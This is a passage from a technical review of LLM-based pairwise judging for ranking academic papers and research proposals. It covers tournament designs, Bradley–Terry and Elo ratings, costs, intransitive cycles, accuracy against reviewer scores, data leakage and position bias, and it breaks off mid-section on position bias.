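In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini compare the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 submissions. After eight Swiss rounds, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.08 with reviewers' scores, too small to distinguish from zero. Random pairing with ten comparisons per paper gave a correlation of 0.41.

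Part of the problem is the scoring, which gives many papers the same total however good the judge's choices are. Huang and Zhou ranked papers by their wins, ties and losses, and a tournament of *R* rounds can produce at most 2*R* + 1 different totals. When they ran 14 rounds on all 11,513 scored submissions, the papers fell into 23 groups, the largest with 2,404 papers, and 14.8% of all pairs had the same total. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same results would separate many of these papers, because it accounts for which others each one beat.

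*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used a related design to rank 20 chatbots, choosing opponents by their current Bradley–Terry scores. The method compares a new chatbot with 5 opponents to place it on a leaderboard of 20. Its rankings agreed with human preferences almost as well as those from a tournament in which every chatbot met every other. But each match combined the judge's verdicts on answers to many questions, so its result was much more reliable than one choice between two papers.

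The designs differ little in cost for a small pool and enormously for a large one. The prices below assume 0.6 cents per comparison, which is what Epstein and colleagues paid for GPT-5-mini to read up to ten pages of each paper:

| Design | 1,000 papers | 30,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 499,500 ($3,000) | 450 million ($2.7 million) |
| 5% of all pairs | 25,000 ($150) | 22.5 million ($135,000) |
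| 40 random rounds | 20,000 ($120) | 600,000 ($3,600) |
| Swiss tournament | 5,000 ($30) | 225,000 ($1,350) |

CNPE compares 5% of all pairs. For its 634 test papers, that is about 10,000 comparisons, with each paper appearing in about 32. With 30,000 papers, each would appear in about 1,500. The total number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the number of papers, just as it does when every pair is compared. With a fixed number of rounds, the total grows in proportion to the number of papers, and with a Swiss tournament it grows only slightly faster than that.

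### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, are a way of updating scores and work with any choice of pairs. Before each comparison, the formula predicts paper A's result from the two current ratings:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

After a comparison, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, *E* is A's expected score, and *K* is usually 32. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A has 1600 and B has 1400, *E* is 0.76, so A gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses.

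Elo's prediction is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, with 400 Elo points equal to a difference of 2.3 in θ. Unlike Bradley–Terry, Elo uses the results one at a time, which makes it easy to add new papers but also makes the ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose three papers start at 1500, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so Bradley–Terry rates them equally. Under Elo, C comes first with 1500.8, B second with 1500.7 and A last with 1498.5. The same three results in a different sequence would give a different ranking.

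Huang and Zhou used Elo for their random pairs and acknowledge that fitting Bradley–Terry would have been better. On the full set of 11,513 papers, they compared ratings based on 15 and on 25 comparisons per paper. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.81, even though the second used all the comparisons in the first. The additional comparisons required 67% more calls but raised the correlation with reviewers' scores only from 0.132 to 0.142.

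Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *LigBench*, a system that rates new research ideas with an adapted Elo formula. The system draws on more than 11,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with known review scores. A language model reduces a new idea to its aim, main advance, methods and planned experiments. The system then finds similar papers and has a model compare the idea with each of them in the same format. The idea's rating goes up or down after every comparison until it settles.

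Because the reference papers have known scores, comparing the new idea with them places it on a reviewer-like scale from 0 to 5, which comparisons among unrated papers can't do. The number of comparisons needed to rate one idea also doesn't have to grow with the collection. But the system compares short summaries, so its ratings can't reflect whether the experiments in a finished paper were done well.

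### Ranking 1,000 submissions to find the borderline ones

Epstein and colleagues tested random pairing and Bradley–Terry on a random sample of 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, of which the conference had accepted 366. GPT-5-mini made 500 comparisons in each of 40 rounds. They measured how well the ranking separated accepted from rejected papers after different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds | Comparisons | Approximate cost | AUC |
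|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | $15 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 5,000 | $30 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 10,000 | $60 | 0.701 |
| 30 | 15,000 | $90 | 0.705 |
| 40 | 20,000 | $120 | 0.708 |

The first five extra rounds raised the AUC by 0.034, and the last ten raised it by 0.003. Zhang and colleagues also found that gains level off. Gains should level off if more comparisons remove random errors but leave the errors that comparisons share. Extending the trend in the table suggests a limit of roughly 0.72, however many comparisons GPT-5-mini makes. The gap between that limit and a perfect AUC of 1 comes partly from the model's consistent errors and partly from the arbitrariness of the conference's own decisions.

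Two smaller tests suggest that a better judge or more text would help identify borderline papers. In the first test, the model ranked 100 papers over five rounds and chose the 20 closest to the acceptance line. About 8 of these were also among the 20 closest in the human ranking when the model read the full papers, compared with about 6 when it read only abstracts. The second test used 20 papers, with a borderline group of 10. GPT-5 correctly identified about 8 of the 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet about 7, and DeepSeek-V3 about 5, as expected by chance. A difference of one paper would change the order of these models.

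Epstein and colleagues would use the ranking only to give borderline papers an extra human review, which they estimate would improve about 24 decisions among 30,000 submissions.

The estimate's most generous assumption is that every changed decision is an improvement. An extra review can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. If 60% of the changes were improvements and 40% were mistakes, the net gain would be about 5 decisions instead of 24.

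The 95% interval, which corresponds to between 3 and 45 improved decisions, treats each removed review as an independent trial. But a paper with four reviews supplies four trials that all depend on the same set of scores. Grouping the trials by paper would probably give a wider interval, which might include zero.

The estimate compares the proposal with assigning spare reviews at random. Area chairs can already request another reviewer for a borderline paper, and some assignment systems send more reviewers to borderline papers once the first human reviews are in. Those first reviews are likely to identify borderline papers better than a model can. The proposal's advantage is that the model can finish before reviewers start work.

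GPT-5-mini was also better at finding the best papers than at finding those near the acceptance line, where the proposal most depends on the ranking. When Epstein and colleagues moved the centre of the group from this line towards the top of the ranking, the overlap with the human ranking increased.

Mistakes do little damage in this scheme, because a paper that the model wrongly considers safe still gets the normal number of reviews. Ranking 30,000 papers would cost about $1,800 at discounted prices, or $75 for each of the 24 improved decisions. The cost per decision would be $40 if 45 were improved and $600 if only 3 were. Epstein and colleagues recommend assigning some of the extra reviews at random, so that authors and area chairs don't treat an extra review as a sign that a paper is borderline.

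### When the choices go round in a circle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking of the three papers then contradicts at least one of its choices. This is called intransitivity, and it can happen without any carelessness. Suppose these are the orders on three criteria:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Rigour | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

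A judge that prefers whichever paper is better on most criteria can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such cycles in real data by ranking one language model above another when it did better on most of several performance measures, such as accuracy and speed. In 51 of 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. The search looked for any example, so it shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most triples contain one. A fixed weighted sum of the criteria, like the one Fan and colleagues use, can't produce a cycle because it gives each paper a single total. A prompt that only lists criteria lets the model weigh them differently for each pair.

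Random errors cause cycles too. A judge that guesses on all three pairs in a triple produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Xu and colleagues measured the rate for judges comparing three chatbots' answers to the same question. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of questions, depending on the chatbots, and the rate was highest when all three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the rate for guessing.

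Position bias caused many of the cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It affected GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 96% of questions. Averaging over both orders of presentation reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%, but some remained even where its preferences were the same in both orders. Asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened position bias but made cycles more frequent, and allowing ties made both worse. Judging research papers is also complex and subjective, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports that cycles in document ranking are linked to complex or subjective tasks, as well as to small models.

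Cycles on single questions did little harm to the ranking of 20 chatbots, since none remained once Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all questions. A pair of papers has no such set of questions, so a ranking of papers has to rely on comparing each paper with many others.

Counting cycles is a cheap check on a judge, because it needs no reference label. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one paper beats both of the others. If every pair of *n* papers has been compared and paper *i* has *w*ᵢ wins, the number of cycles is therefore

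*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)/2.

Five papers form 10 triples. A triple is a cycle unless one paper beats the other two, and a paper with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. If the five papers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, then 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 triples are not cycles and the remaining 2 are. Five papers can have at most 5 cycles, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, where 1 means no cycles.

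Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used this coefficient to test three small open models on deciding which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen was the best on all four at producing the same ranking twice, even though it had the most cycles on three. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. It doesn't guarantee a fair one either, because a judge that always picks the longer paper never produces a cycle.

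They also found that the share of triples with cycles stayed about the same as the number of people grew. They contrast this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the share falls towards zero, because each added item extends the range of strengths and the items in most triples end up far apart. But they varied the number of people by taking random subsets of one set of comparisons, and a random subset has the same share on average as the whole set. New submissions to a conference mostly fall within the existing range of quality, so the share would probably also stay about the same as the pool grew.

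The cycle rate for research papers is still unclear. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor the CNPE developers report one, although both fit a model that assumes consistent preferences apart from random error. The data to measure it may already exist. With 20,000 random comparisons among 1,000 papers, about 10,000 triples should have all three pairs compared. Epstein and colleagues plan to release GPT-5-mini's choices, so anyone could count the cycles without paying for more comparisons.

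## How accurate the models are, and whether comparing beats scoring

The main tests of LLM judges on research papers give these results:

| Judge | Material | Label | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 7,158 ICLR 2024 papers | Citations | Average for the papers it accepts | 20.00 (reviewers: 19.36) |
| CNPE, trained | 634 ICLR 2025 papers | Mean review score | Pairwise accuracy of the final ranking | 64.5% |
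| NAIPv2, trained | 1,029 ICLR 2025 papers | Acceptance | AUC | 0.782 |
| SciJudge, trained | 1,000 pairs from arXiv | Citations | Right in both orders | 82.7% |
| SciJudge, trained | 611 pairs from ICLR, 2017 to 2026 | Mean review score | Right in both orders | 88.5% |

No two rows share the same material, label and scoring rule, so a higher number doesn't mean a better judge.

### GPT-4o mini on ICLR 2024

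Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions, combined its choices into a ranking, and accepted the top 2,235 papers, the same number as the conference. They then compared average citation counts for papers chosen in different ways:

| Method of choosing | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Comparisons by GPT-4o mini | 20.00 |
| The same, with the conference's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
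| ICLR's own decisions | 19.36 |
| Ratings by GPT-4o mini | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

With about 1,000 comparisons, the model did no better than random choice, because most papers had not yet appeared in any comparison. The average rose steadily until about 100,000 comparisons and then levelled off near 20.

The papers the model accepted had about as many citations on average as those the reviewers accepted, though most were different papers. The model and the reviewers agreed on accepting 918 papers, and each accepted 1,317 that the other rejected. The shared papers contribute equally to both averages, so the 0.64 difference in average citations comes entirely from the others. The papers that only the model accepted must have averaged about 1.1 more citations than those that only the reviewers accepted (0.64 × 2,235/1,317).

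This is impressive in one way, because ICLR had rejected the papers that only the model chose, so they missed out on the citations that acceptance itself brings. But some research areas attract more citations than others. When Zhang and colleagues made the model accept the same share of papers from each area as the reviewers had, its average fell by about one citation, to slightly below the reviewers' average.

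They also argue that the model agrees with reviewers about as well as two human committees agree. The model accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR accepted, and in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment the second committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first accepted.

These percentages aren't comparable, because ICLR accepted a larger share of its papers. A random choice of 2,235 papers would have included 31% of the ones ICLR accepted. The NeurIPS committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so a random choice there would have included about 23% of the accepted ones. The model therefore beat chance by 10 percentage points, and the second NeurIPS committee beat chance by 25.

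Cohen's kappa corrects for this difference. The decisions on ICLR 2024 were:

| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **ICLR accepted** | 918 | 1,317 |
| **ICLR rejected** | 1,317 | 3,606 |

The model and the conference agreed on 4,524 of the 7,158 papers, or 63.2%. Chance alone would give 0.312² + 0.688², or 57.1%, so

κ = (0.632 − 0.571) / (1 − 0.571) = 0.14.

The NeurIPS committees had a kappa of 0.31 to 0.34. At ICLR's acceptance rate, a second committee with a kappa of 0.33 would have accepted about 54% of the papers that the first accepted. At ICLR 2023, the model accepted 42% of the papers that reviewers accepted, which gives a kappa of about 0.15 if the model again accepted as many papers as the conference.

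The choices were still better than random. The model accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR chose as orals, 47% of the spotlights, 39% of the posters and 27% of the rejected papers. If we draw one accepted and one rejected paper and use the model's decisions to pick the stronger, counting a tie as half right, the model scores 57%. By the same method, one NeurIPS committee's decisions in 2014 scored 67% when measured against the other committee's.

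### Models trained on review scores

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* reports tests of CNPE and several other systems on the same 634 papers. The accuracies below are for final rankings, after the method combines about 10,000 choices, so CNPE's accuracy on a single choice is probably lower.

| System | Pairwise accuracy | AUC | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNPE (7 billion parameters) | 64.5% | 0.741 | 0.35 |
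| DeepReview-14B, trained to review and score | 64.2% | 0.662 | 0.25 |
| DeepReview-7B, trained to review and score | 60.4% | 0.592 | 0.09 |
| Prompted comparison, three general models | 58.4% to 60.7% | 0.605 to 0.633 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| CNPE's model before training | 52.9% | 0.523 | 0.05 |

The prompted models used Zhang and colleagues' method, and their kappas are close to GPT-4o mini's 0.14 on ICLR 2024. CNPE's kappa of 0.35 is about the same as the kappa for two NeurIPS committees, but CNPE's comes from a much smaller sample and a different conference.

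In its main result, CNPE beat DeepReview-14B by 21.8% on average. For each of eight measures, the CNPE developers divided every system's result by the best result. CNPE was best on all eight, so its average is 1. DeepReview-14B's average is 0.821, which makes CNPE's average 21.8% higher (1/0.821 = 1.218).

Here are DeepReview-14B's results as a share of CNPE's:

| Measure | DeepReview-14B / CNPE |
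|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.995 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on acceptance | 0.95 |
| F1 score on acceptance | 0.93 |
| AUC | 0.89 |
| NDCG@20, quality of the top 20 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 |
| MAP@20, good papers in the top 20 | 0.21 |

Without MAP@20, the average gain falls from 21.8% to 10.1%. For each good paper in the first 20 places of the ranking, MAP@20 takes the share of papers down to that place that are good, and it divides the sum of these shares by 20. CNPE scored 0.71 and DeepReview-14B scored 0.15. If 31.4% of papers count as good, a random order would be expected to score about 0.14. DeepReview-14B was therefore hardly better than random at putting good papers in the top 20, even though it ordered the whole pool almost as well as CNPE.

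CNPE has a real advantage in picking a short list of the best papers, but 20 places are too few to measure its size well. Its advantage in ranking all 634 papers is 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to mean much with that many papers.

NAIPv2 has the highest published AUC of these systems, 0.782 against CNPE's 0.741, but Zhao and colleagues tested it on a different sample of ICLR 2025 papers, so these figures don't establish which is better. They also trained a small network to predict acceptance from the reviewers' actual scores. Its AUC was 0.894 rather than 1 because the area chairs' decisions don't follow the scores exactly. NAIPv2 covers about 72% of the gap between chance (0.5) and 0.894, and a prompted GPT-5-mini covers about 39%.

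The AUC of 0.782 may be slightly too high. Zhao and colleagues say they tuned the system on separate validation papers, but 0.782 is also the best AUC in most of their comparisons of alternative settings. If they chose the best of many settings using the test papers, that would favour settings that happened to suit those papers. Many of the alternatives scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

Both systems can also tell stronger papers from weaker ones to some extent at conferences they were not trained on. NAIPv2's average score rose from rejected NeurIPS papers to posters, then spotlights, then orals. CNPE placed accepted papers 18.5 percentile points above rejected ones at ICML and 15.9 points above them at NeurIPS. If these are differences between mean percentiles, they correspond to AUCs of 0.685 and 0.659 (0.5 plus the gap divided by 100). The gaps were smaller, between 5.2 and 11.4 points, at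 three computational linguistics conferences, where both groups of papers had been accepted.

### SciJudge and the choice of pairs

Tong and colleagues compared the most accurate version of SciJudge, which has 30 billion parameters, with general-purpose models on 1,000 pairs of arXiv papers. A judge had to pick the more cited paper in both orders:

| Field | SciJudge | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83.5% | 87.5% |
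| Mathematics | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Physics | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Other fields | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| All pairs | 82.7% | 81.6% |

SciJudge's overall lead over GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, is 11 pairs out of 1,000. Each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which is better. In computer science, GPT-5.4 and two other general-purpose models, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1, scored higher than SciJudge. Training did raise the accuracy of SciJudge's base model from 69.7% to 82.7%.

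SciJudge did even better on ICLR papers, picking the paper with the higher mean review score in 88.5% of pairs, although it was trained only on citations. CNPE, which was trained on ICLR review scores, ordered 64.5% of pairs correctly.

The reason is that CNPE's figure covers all pairs of papers in its sample, while SciJudge's pairs each had one paper from near the top of the ratings and one from near the bottom. We can estimate what CNPE would score on such pairs. If a judge's scores and the review scores are jointly normal, an accuracy of 64.5% on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of

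*r* = sin(π × (0.645 − 0.5)) = 0.44.

Papers in the top and bottom tenths of a normal distribution are 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. The judge's scores for them would then differ by 0.44 × 3.5, or 1.54, on average. The difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 1.3, mostly because of the judge's errors. The probability that the better paper has the higher score is therefore

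Φ(1.54/1.3) = 88%.

A judge that is right on 64.5% of random pairs should therefore get about 88% on pairs drawn from the top and bottom tenths. The match with SciJudge's 88.5% is partly luck, because Tong and colleagues also removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or divided, which makes the pairs easier, and required both answers to be right, which makes the test harder. Still, judges of similar ability could score 88.5% on one test and 64.5% on the other.

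### Results outside computer science

Most of SciJudge's training pairs came from physics, so the version that Tong and colleagues trained only on computer science is a better test of whether its judgement carries over to an unfamiliar field. That version's accuracy on physics was 70.9%, compared with 64.4% before training and 81.2% for the version trained on all fields. In mathematics, the three figures were 83.3%, 79.9% and 89.7%. In both fields, training on computer science alone produced less than half of the gain from training on all fields.

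Biology papers were harder for SciJudge, which scored 70.6% on 160 pairs from bioRxiv, another website for papers that may not yet be published. That was only 5.6 percentage points (9 pairs) more than the same model scored before training. These pairs should have been easier than the arXiv pairs in one respect, because the less cited paper had at most a quarter of the other's citations, rather than at most half.

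All of these figures concern citations. Tests against expert reviews are rare outside computer science because few reviews there are public. Fan and colleagues had to collect preferences from seven researchers for their work on quantum computing.

### Leakage

If a model's training data included the test papers or information about their later reception, this leakage can raise its accuracy without improving its judgement. For example, a model trained on hundreds of papers that use a method may recognise the method's name in an abstract and correctly predict that the paper became influential, but it couldn't do this for a newly submitted paper.

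Zhao and colleagues also describe leakage between studies. Research groups build training and test sets from the same few conferences, so one group's test papers may be among another's training papers. The CNPE developers left one system, ReviewRL, out of their comparison because its training set overlapped with their test set.

The simplest protection against leakage is to test a model on papers that appeared after its release. CNPE and NAIPv2 were both tested on papers from ICLR 2025. CNPE uses Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, before ICLR published those submissions, and NAIPv2 uses Llama 3, also from 2024. CNPE's developers also tested newer general-purpose models, which they acknowledge could have been trained on the outcomes. CNPE still beat these models, so leakage can't explain its lead.

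Zhang and colleagues' test is less protected against the possibility that the model's training data included the papers' reviews and decisions. OpenAI says GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023. ICLR 2024 submissions became public at about that time and their reviews came later, so the training data probably included little about their reception. But they also report results for ICLR 2023, whose reviews and decisions had been public for months by then.

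Tong and colleagues checked most carefully whether having seen the papers in advance affected a model's accuracy. They tested SciJudge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, and the 30-billion-parameter version scored 83.1%. Some of those papers appeared before its base model was released at the end of July 2025. This version scored 83.4% on pairs from January to July and 81.4% on pairs from September to December. The second figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points because it comes from only 194 pairs, but it rules out a large effect from having seen the papers.

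Some leakage could remain. SciJudge's training papers date from before 2025, but Tong and colleagues appear to have collected those papers' citation counts in December 2025. A 2024 paper's count would therefore include citations from 2025 and give some indication of which topics were popular that year. Someone judging the test papers as they came out would not have had this information.

Memorization is harder to rule out for GPT-5.4 than for SciJudge, because Tong and colleagues don't report GPT-5.4's score on the 2025 papers. Its 81.6% comes from the main test, which uses papers from before 2025. A recent model's training data may include a lot about those papers, so the score could partly reflect memorization.

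### Judging new ideas

New research ideas have no citations or reviews for a model to remember, and LLM judges have agreed with experts less often on ideas than on published work. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto rewrote ICLR 2024 papers as project proposals, paired accepted papers with rejected ones, and asked models which one the conference had accepted. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 71.4% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 61.1%.

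They then had experts review new ideas written by people and by a model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared these ideas, it agreed with the experts on which were good and which were bad only 53.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Leakage may account for some of the drop, since Anthropic released the model five months after ICLR announced its decisions. Disagreement among the experts probably accounts for more. When the reviewers were split into two halves, the halves agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time.

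Newer models agree with experts more often. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals, then had 14 language models judge the same pairs. If the expert called a tie, the model got half a point. On overall quality, the models scored between 59.5% (GPT-4o) and 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro), compared with 50.6% for random guessing. They did worst on feasibility, where the best score was 64.6%.

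Experts who judged the same pair agreed 56.8% of the time, and Chen and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61 between experts. If A and B were the only verdicts, 56.8% agreement would give a chance-corrected value of about 0.14. The 56.8% must therefore count exact matches among more than two verdicts, such as a win, a loss and a tie. That is a harder test than the models faced, so the figure doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was better than a second expert.

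A more useful comparison is with a judge that ignores the ideas. The proposals came from 24 AI systems, whose Elo ratings from the experts' votes ranged from 675 to 1294. A judge that recognised which system wrote each proposal and always picked the higher-rated system would score about 73%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. This estimate assumes the usual Elo scale and that every pair of systems meets equally often. A model could therefore do well by detecting general differences between systems, such as how detailed their proposals are, without being able to tell a system's good ideas from its bad ones.

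In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, as judges of pairs of proposals on language-processing topics. Each verdict was a win for one proposal or a tie. The models gave the same verdict as a human researcher in 63.7% to 65.0% of cases and the opposite one in 7.3% to 10.0%. In the rest, either the model or the researcher called a tie and the other picked a winner. The two researchers gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases.

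These results come from only ten topics. Every pair also compared a proposal from Ma and colleagues' own system with one from a rival system, and both the models and the researchers generally rated Ma and colleagues' system higher. A judge that always preferred that system would also have agreed with the researchers fairly often.

None of these tests used the newest models of late 2026, so they may understate what current models can do. The evidence so far that newer models judge better is mixed. GPT-4o came last of the 14 models in *Ideation Arena*, but GPT-5.1 came only ninth as a judge of overall quality, even though the experts rated its own proposals highest.

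### Does comparing beat scoring?

The argument for comparing papers rather than scoring them is that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones, comparisons need no shared scale, and errors average out over many comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues support the first premise with a 2008 study of people judging search results. In their own test, the papers GPT-4o mini chose by comparison had an average of 20.00 citations, and those it chose by rating had 11.41. This suggests that the premise holds for language models too, although the two methods differed in more than the kind of judgement. For the ratings, the model wrote three reviews of each paper and combined them into one score, which takes about 29,000 calls. Zhang and colleagues budgeted 3 million calls for the comparisons, about 100 times as many. The ratings also left many papers tied.

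Zhao and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini leaves less room for ties, because they asked for scores between 0 and 1 with two decimal places. The model saw only titles and abstracts. They also trained Llama 3 in three ways:

| Model | AUC when scoring one paper | AUC when comparing two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, longer prompt | 0.654 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5-mini, shorter prompt | 0.637 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3, trained in the same format | 0.633 | 0.720 |
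| Llama 3, trained on pairs (NAIPv2) | 0.782 | – |

Scoring and comparing did equally well with the longer prompt. With the shorter prompt, comparing was ahead by 0.022, a small difference for 1,029 papers. Spearman's correlation with the review labels was slightly higher for scoring with the longer prompt (0.315 against 0.297) and higher for comparing with the shorter one (0.316 against 0.278).

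The CNPE developers' results are also mixed. They ran the same three models with two scoring systems, The AI Scientist's reviewer and AgentReview, and with Zhang and colleagues' comparison method. Pairwise accuracies were:

| Model | The AI Scientist, scoring | AgentReview, scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 60.5% | 51.9% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.6% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
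| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.7% | 58.8% | 60.7% |

Comparing did best with two of the models, and The AI Scientist's scores did best with the third. Ties don't seem to have lowered the scoring systems' accuracy, because converting their rank correlations to accuracies gives almost the same figures. With GPT-oss-120B, the two scoring systems, The AI Scientist and AgentReview, differ from each other by more than either differs from comparison, so prompt design may matter as much as the choice between scoring and comparing. Language models may find comparing a little easier than scoring, but these results don't show an advantage as large as the one in Zhang and colleagues' test.

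Differences in scoring scales are the strongest reason to compare papers rather than score them when the reviewers are human, because some reviewers are more generous than others. A single prompted model applies its own scale to every paper, so comparing helps it less. Differences in scale also affect models trained on human scores, because those scores come from many reviewers, fields and years.

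Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that pairs do help there, though perhaps for another reason. Training Llama 3 to predict each paper's score gave an AUC of 0.633. Training it on pairs from any field and year gave 0.739, and limiting the pairs to the same topic cluster and year gave 0.782. Only the last step removed differences in scale between fields and years, and it accounts for less than a third of the gain. The rest came from training the model to order papers instead of predicting their scores. Once trained, NAIPv2 scores each paper separately, without comparing it to others.

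The third premise is true of random errors but not of errors that recur in many comparisons. In the tests by Epstein and colleagues, the AUC was already levelling off at 0.708 after 40 rounds. Scores can also be averaged, since a program could ask for a score several times with different prompts or models. A fair test would give both methods the same number of calls or the same amount of text to read. Many short comparisons can require more reading than full reviews. CNPE reads about 770 tokens per pair, so 10,000 comparisons come to 7.7 million tokens, while DeepReview would read about 6.8 million to review the same 634 papers in full.

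Training on comparisons has clearer support. CNPE's model was 52.9% accurate before training. Fine-tuning alone raised its accuracy to 61.6%, reinforcement learning alone to 60.2%, and the two together to 64.5%. This doesn't show that training on pairs is better than training on scores, because the developers didn't train the same model to give scores. The closest comparison is with DeepReview-7B, a model of the same size whose training set contained all of CNPE's training papers and more. It was 4.1 percentage points less accurate than CNPE, though it also had to write full reviews. Zhao and colleagues' test is more direct because it used the same architecture and review labels for both kinds of training.

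Comparison may also strengthen a judge's biases. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that language models judging general text favoured long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers than when they judged each one alone. A superficial difference is easy to notice when two answers are side by side, and it can decide the choice. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added such distracting features to weaker answers. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of comparisons. When the judge scored each answer separately, the order of the two changed in only 9% of cases.

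Jeong and colleagues' remedy is to have the model analyse each answer separately before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues similarly prompt the model to write a short review of each paper before choosing, but it still favoured some topics and institutions more than the conference's reviewers did. They don't report the same measurements for the model's ratings, so their results can't show whether comparing caused these preferences or the model would have had them anyway.

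## The effect of presentation order

A prompt has to put one paper before the other, and the order can change which paper the model prefers. Position bias is a model's tendency to favour the paper in a given place in the prompt, whatever its content.

### Telling bias from noise

A judge that prefers a different paper after the two swap positions has chosen the same position both times, either the first or the second.

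A noisy judge can change its answer when the order of the papers is swapped even if it has no bias, so changed answers alone don't prove bias. Suppose an unbiased judge picks paper A with probability *p* in either order. It picks the paper shown first both times if it chooses A when A comes first and B when B comes first, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). It picks the paper shown second both times with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is equal. Noise therefore splits the changed answers evenly between the two positions on average, unless the judge is also biased towards one of them.

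Researchers report two measures, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls position consistency and preference fairness. Position consistency is the share of answers that stay the same when the two papers swap places. Preference fairness describes how the remaining answers split between favouring whichever paper is shown first and favouring whichever is shown second.

A judge might change its answer on 25 of 100 pairs when the order of the papers is reversed. If it chose the paper shown first both times on 13 of those pairs and the paper shown second both times on 12, there is no sign of bias toward either position. A split of 16 to 9 is only weak evidence of bias, since chance alone would produce one at least that uneven 23% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 3 would occur by chance about once in 6,400 tests.

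Another check is to repeat the question with the papers in the same order. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, calls this repetition stability. If a judge changes its answer on 20% of exact repeats and 25% of swaps, the order of the papers explains little of its inconsistency.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into strength scores, can include position bias as one extra number. If θ₁ is the score of the paper in first place and θ₂ the score of the paper in second place, the probability that the judge picks first place is

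P(first place wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂ + *b*)).

The order term *b* is positive for a judge that favours the paper shown first, negative for one that favours the paper shown second and zero for an unbiased one. With *b* = 0.8, a judge picks the first of two equal papers 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, of the time.

Now suppose paper A is stronger than paper B by 0.5. These are A's chances of winning:

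| | Unbiased judge | Judge with *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A in first place | 62.2% | 78.6% |
| A in second place | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of both orders | 62.2% | 60.6% |

When the stronger paper, A, is shown second, it loses more often than it wins. Averaging the results from both orders puts A ahead again, but by less than an unbiased judge would. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that, under the model, the average always favours the same paper as the judge's underlying preference, and that any bias pulls the average towards 50%.

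With *b* = 0.8 the loss is small. With *b* = 4.7, roughly the strength of one judge described below, A would win 99.5% of the time in one position and 1.5% in the other. Averaging the two gives 50.5%, which removes almost all of A's real advantage without unfairly favouring either paper.

### Why close pairs change most

The same bias changes many verdicts on close pairs and few on lopsided ones. With *b* = 0.8 and independent answers in the two orders, the model predicts:

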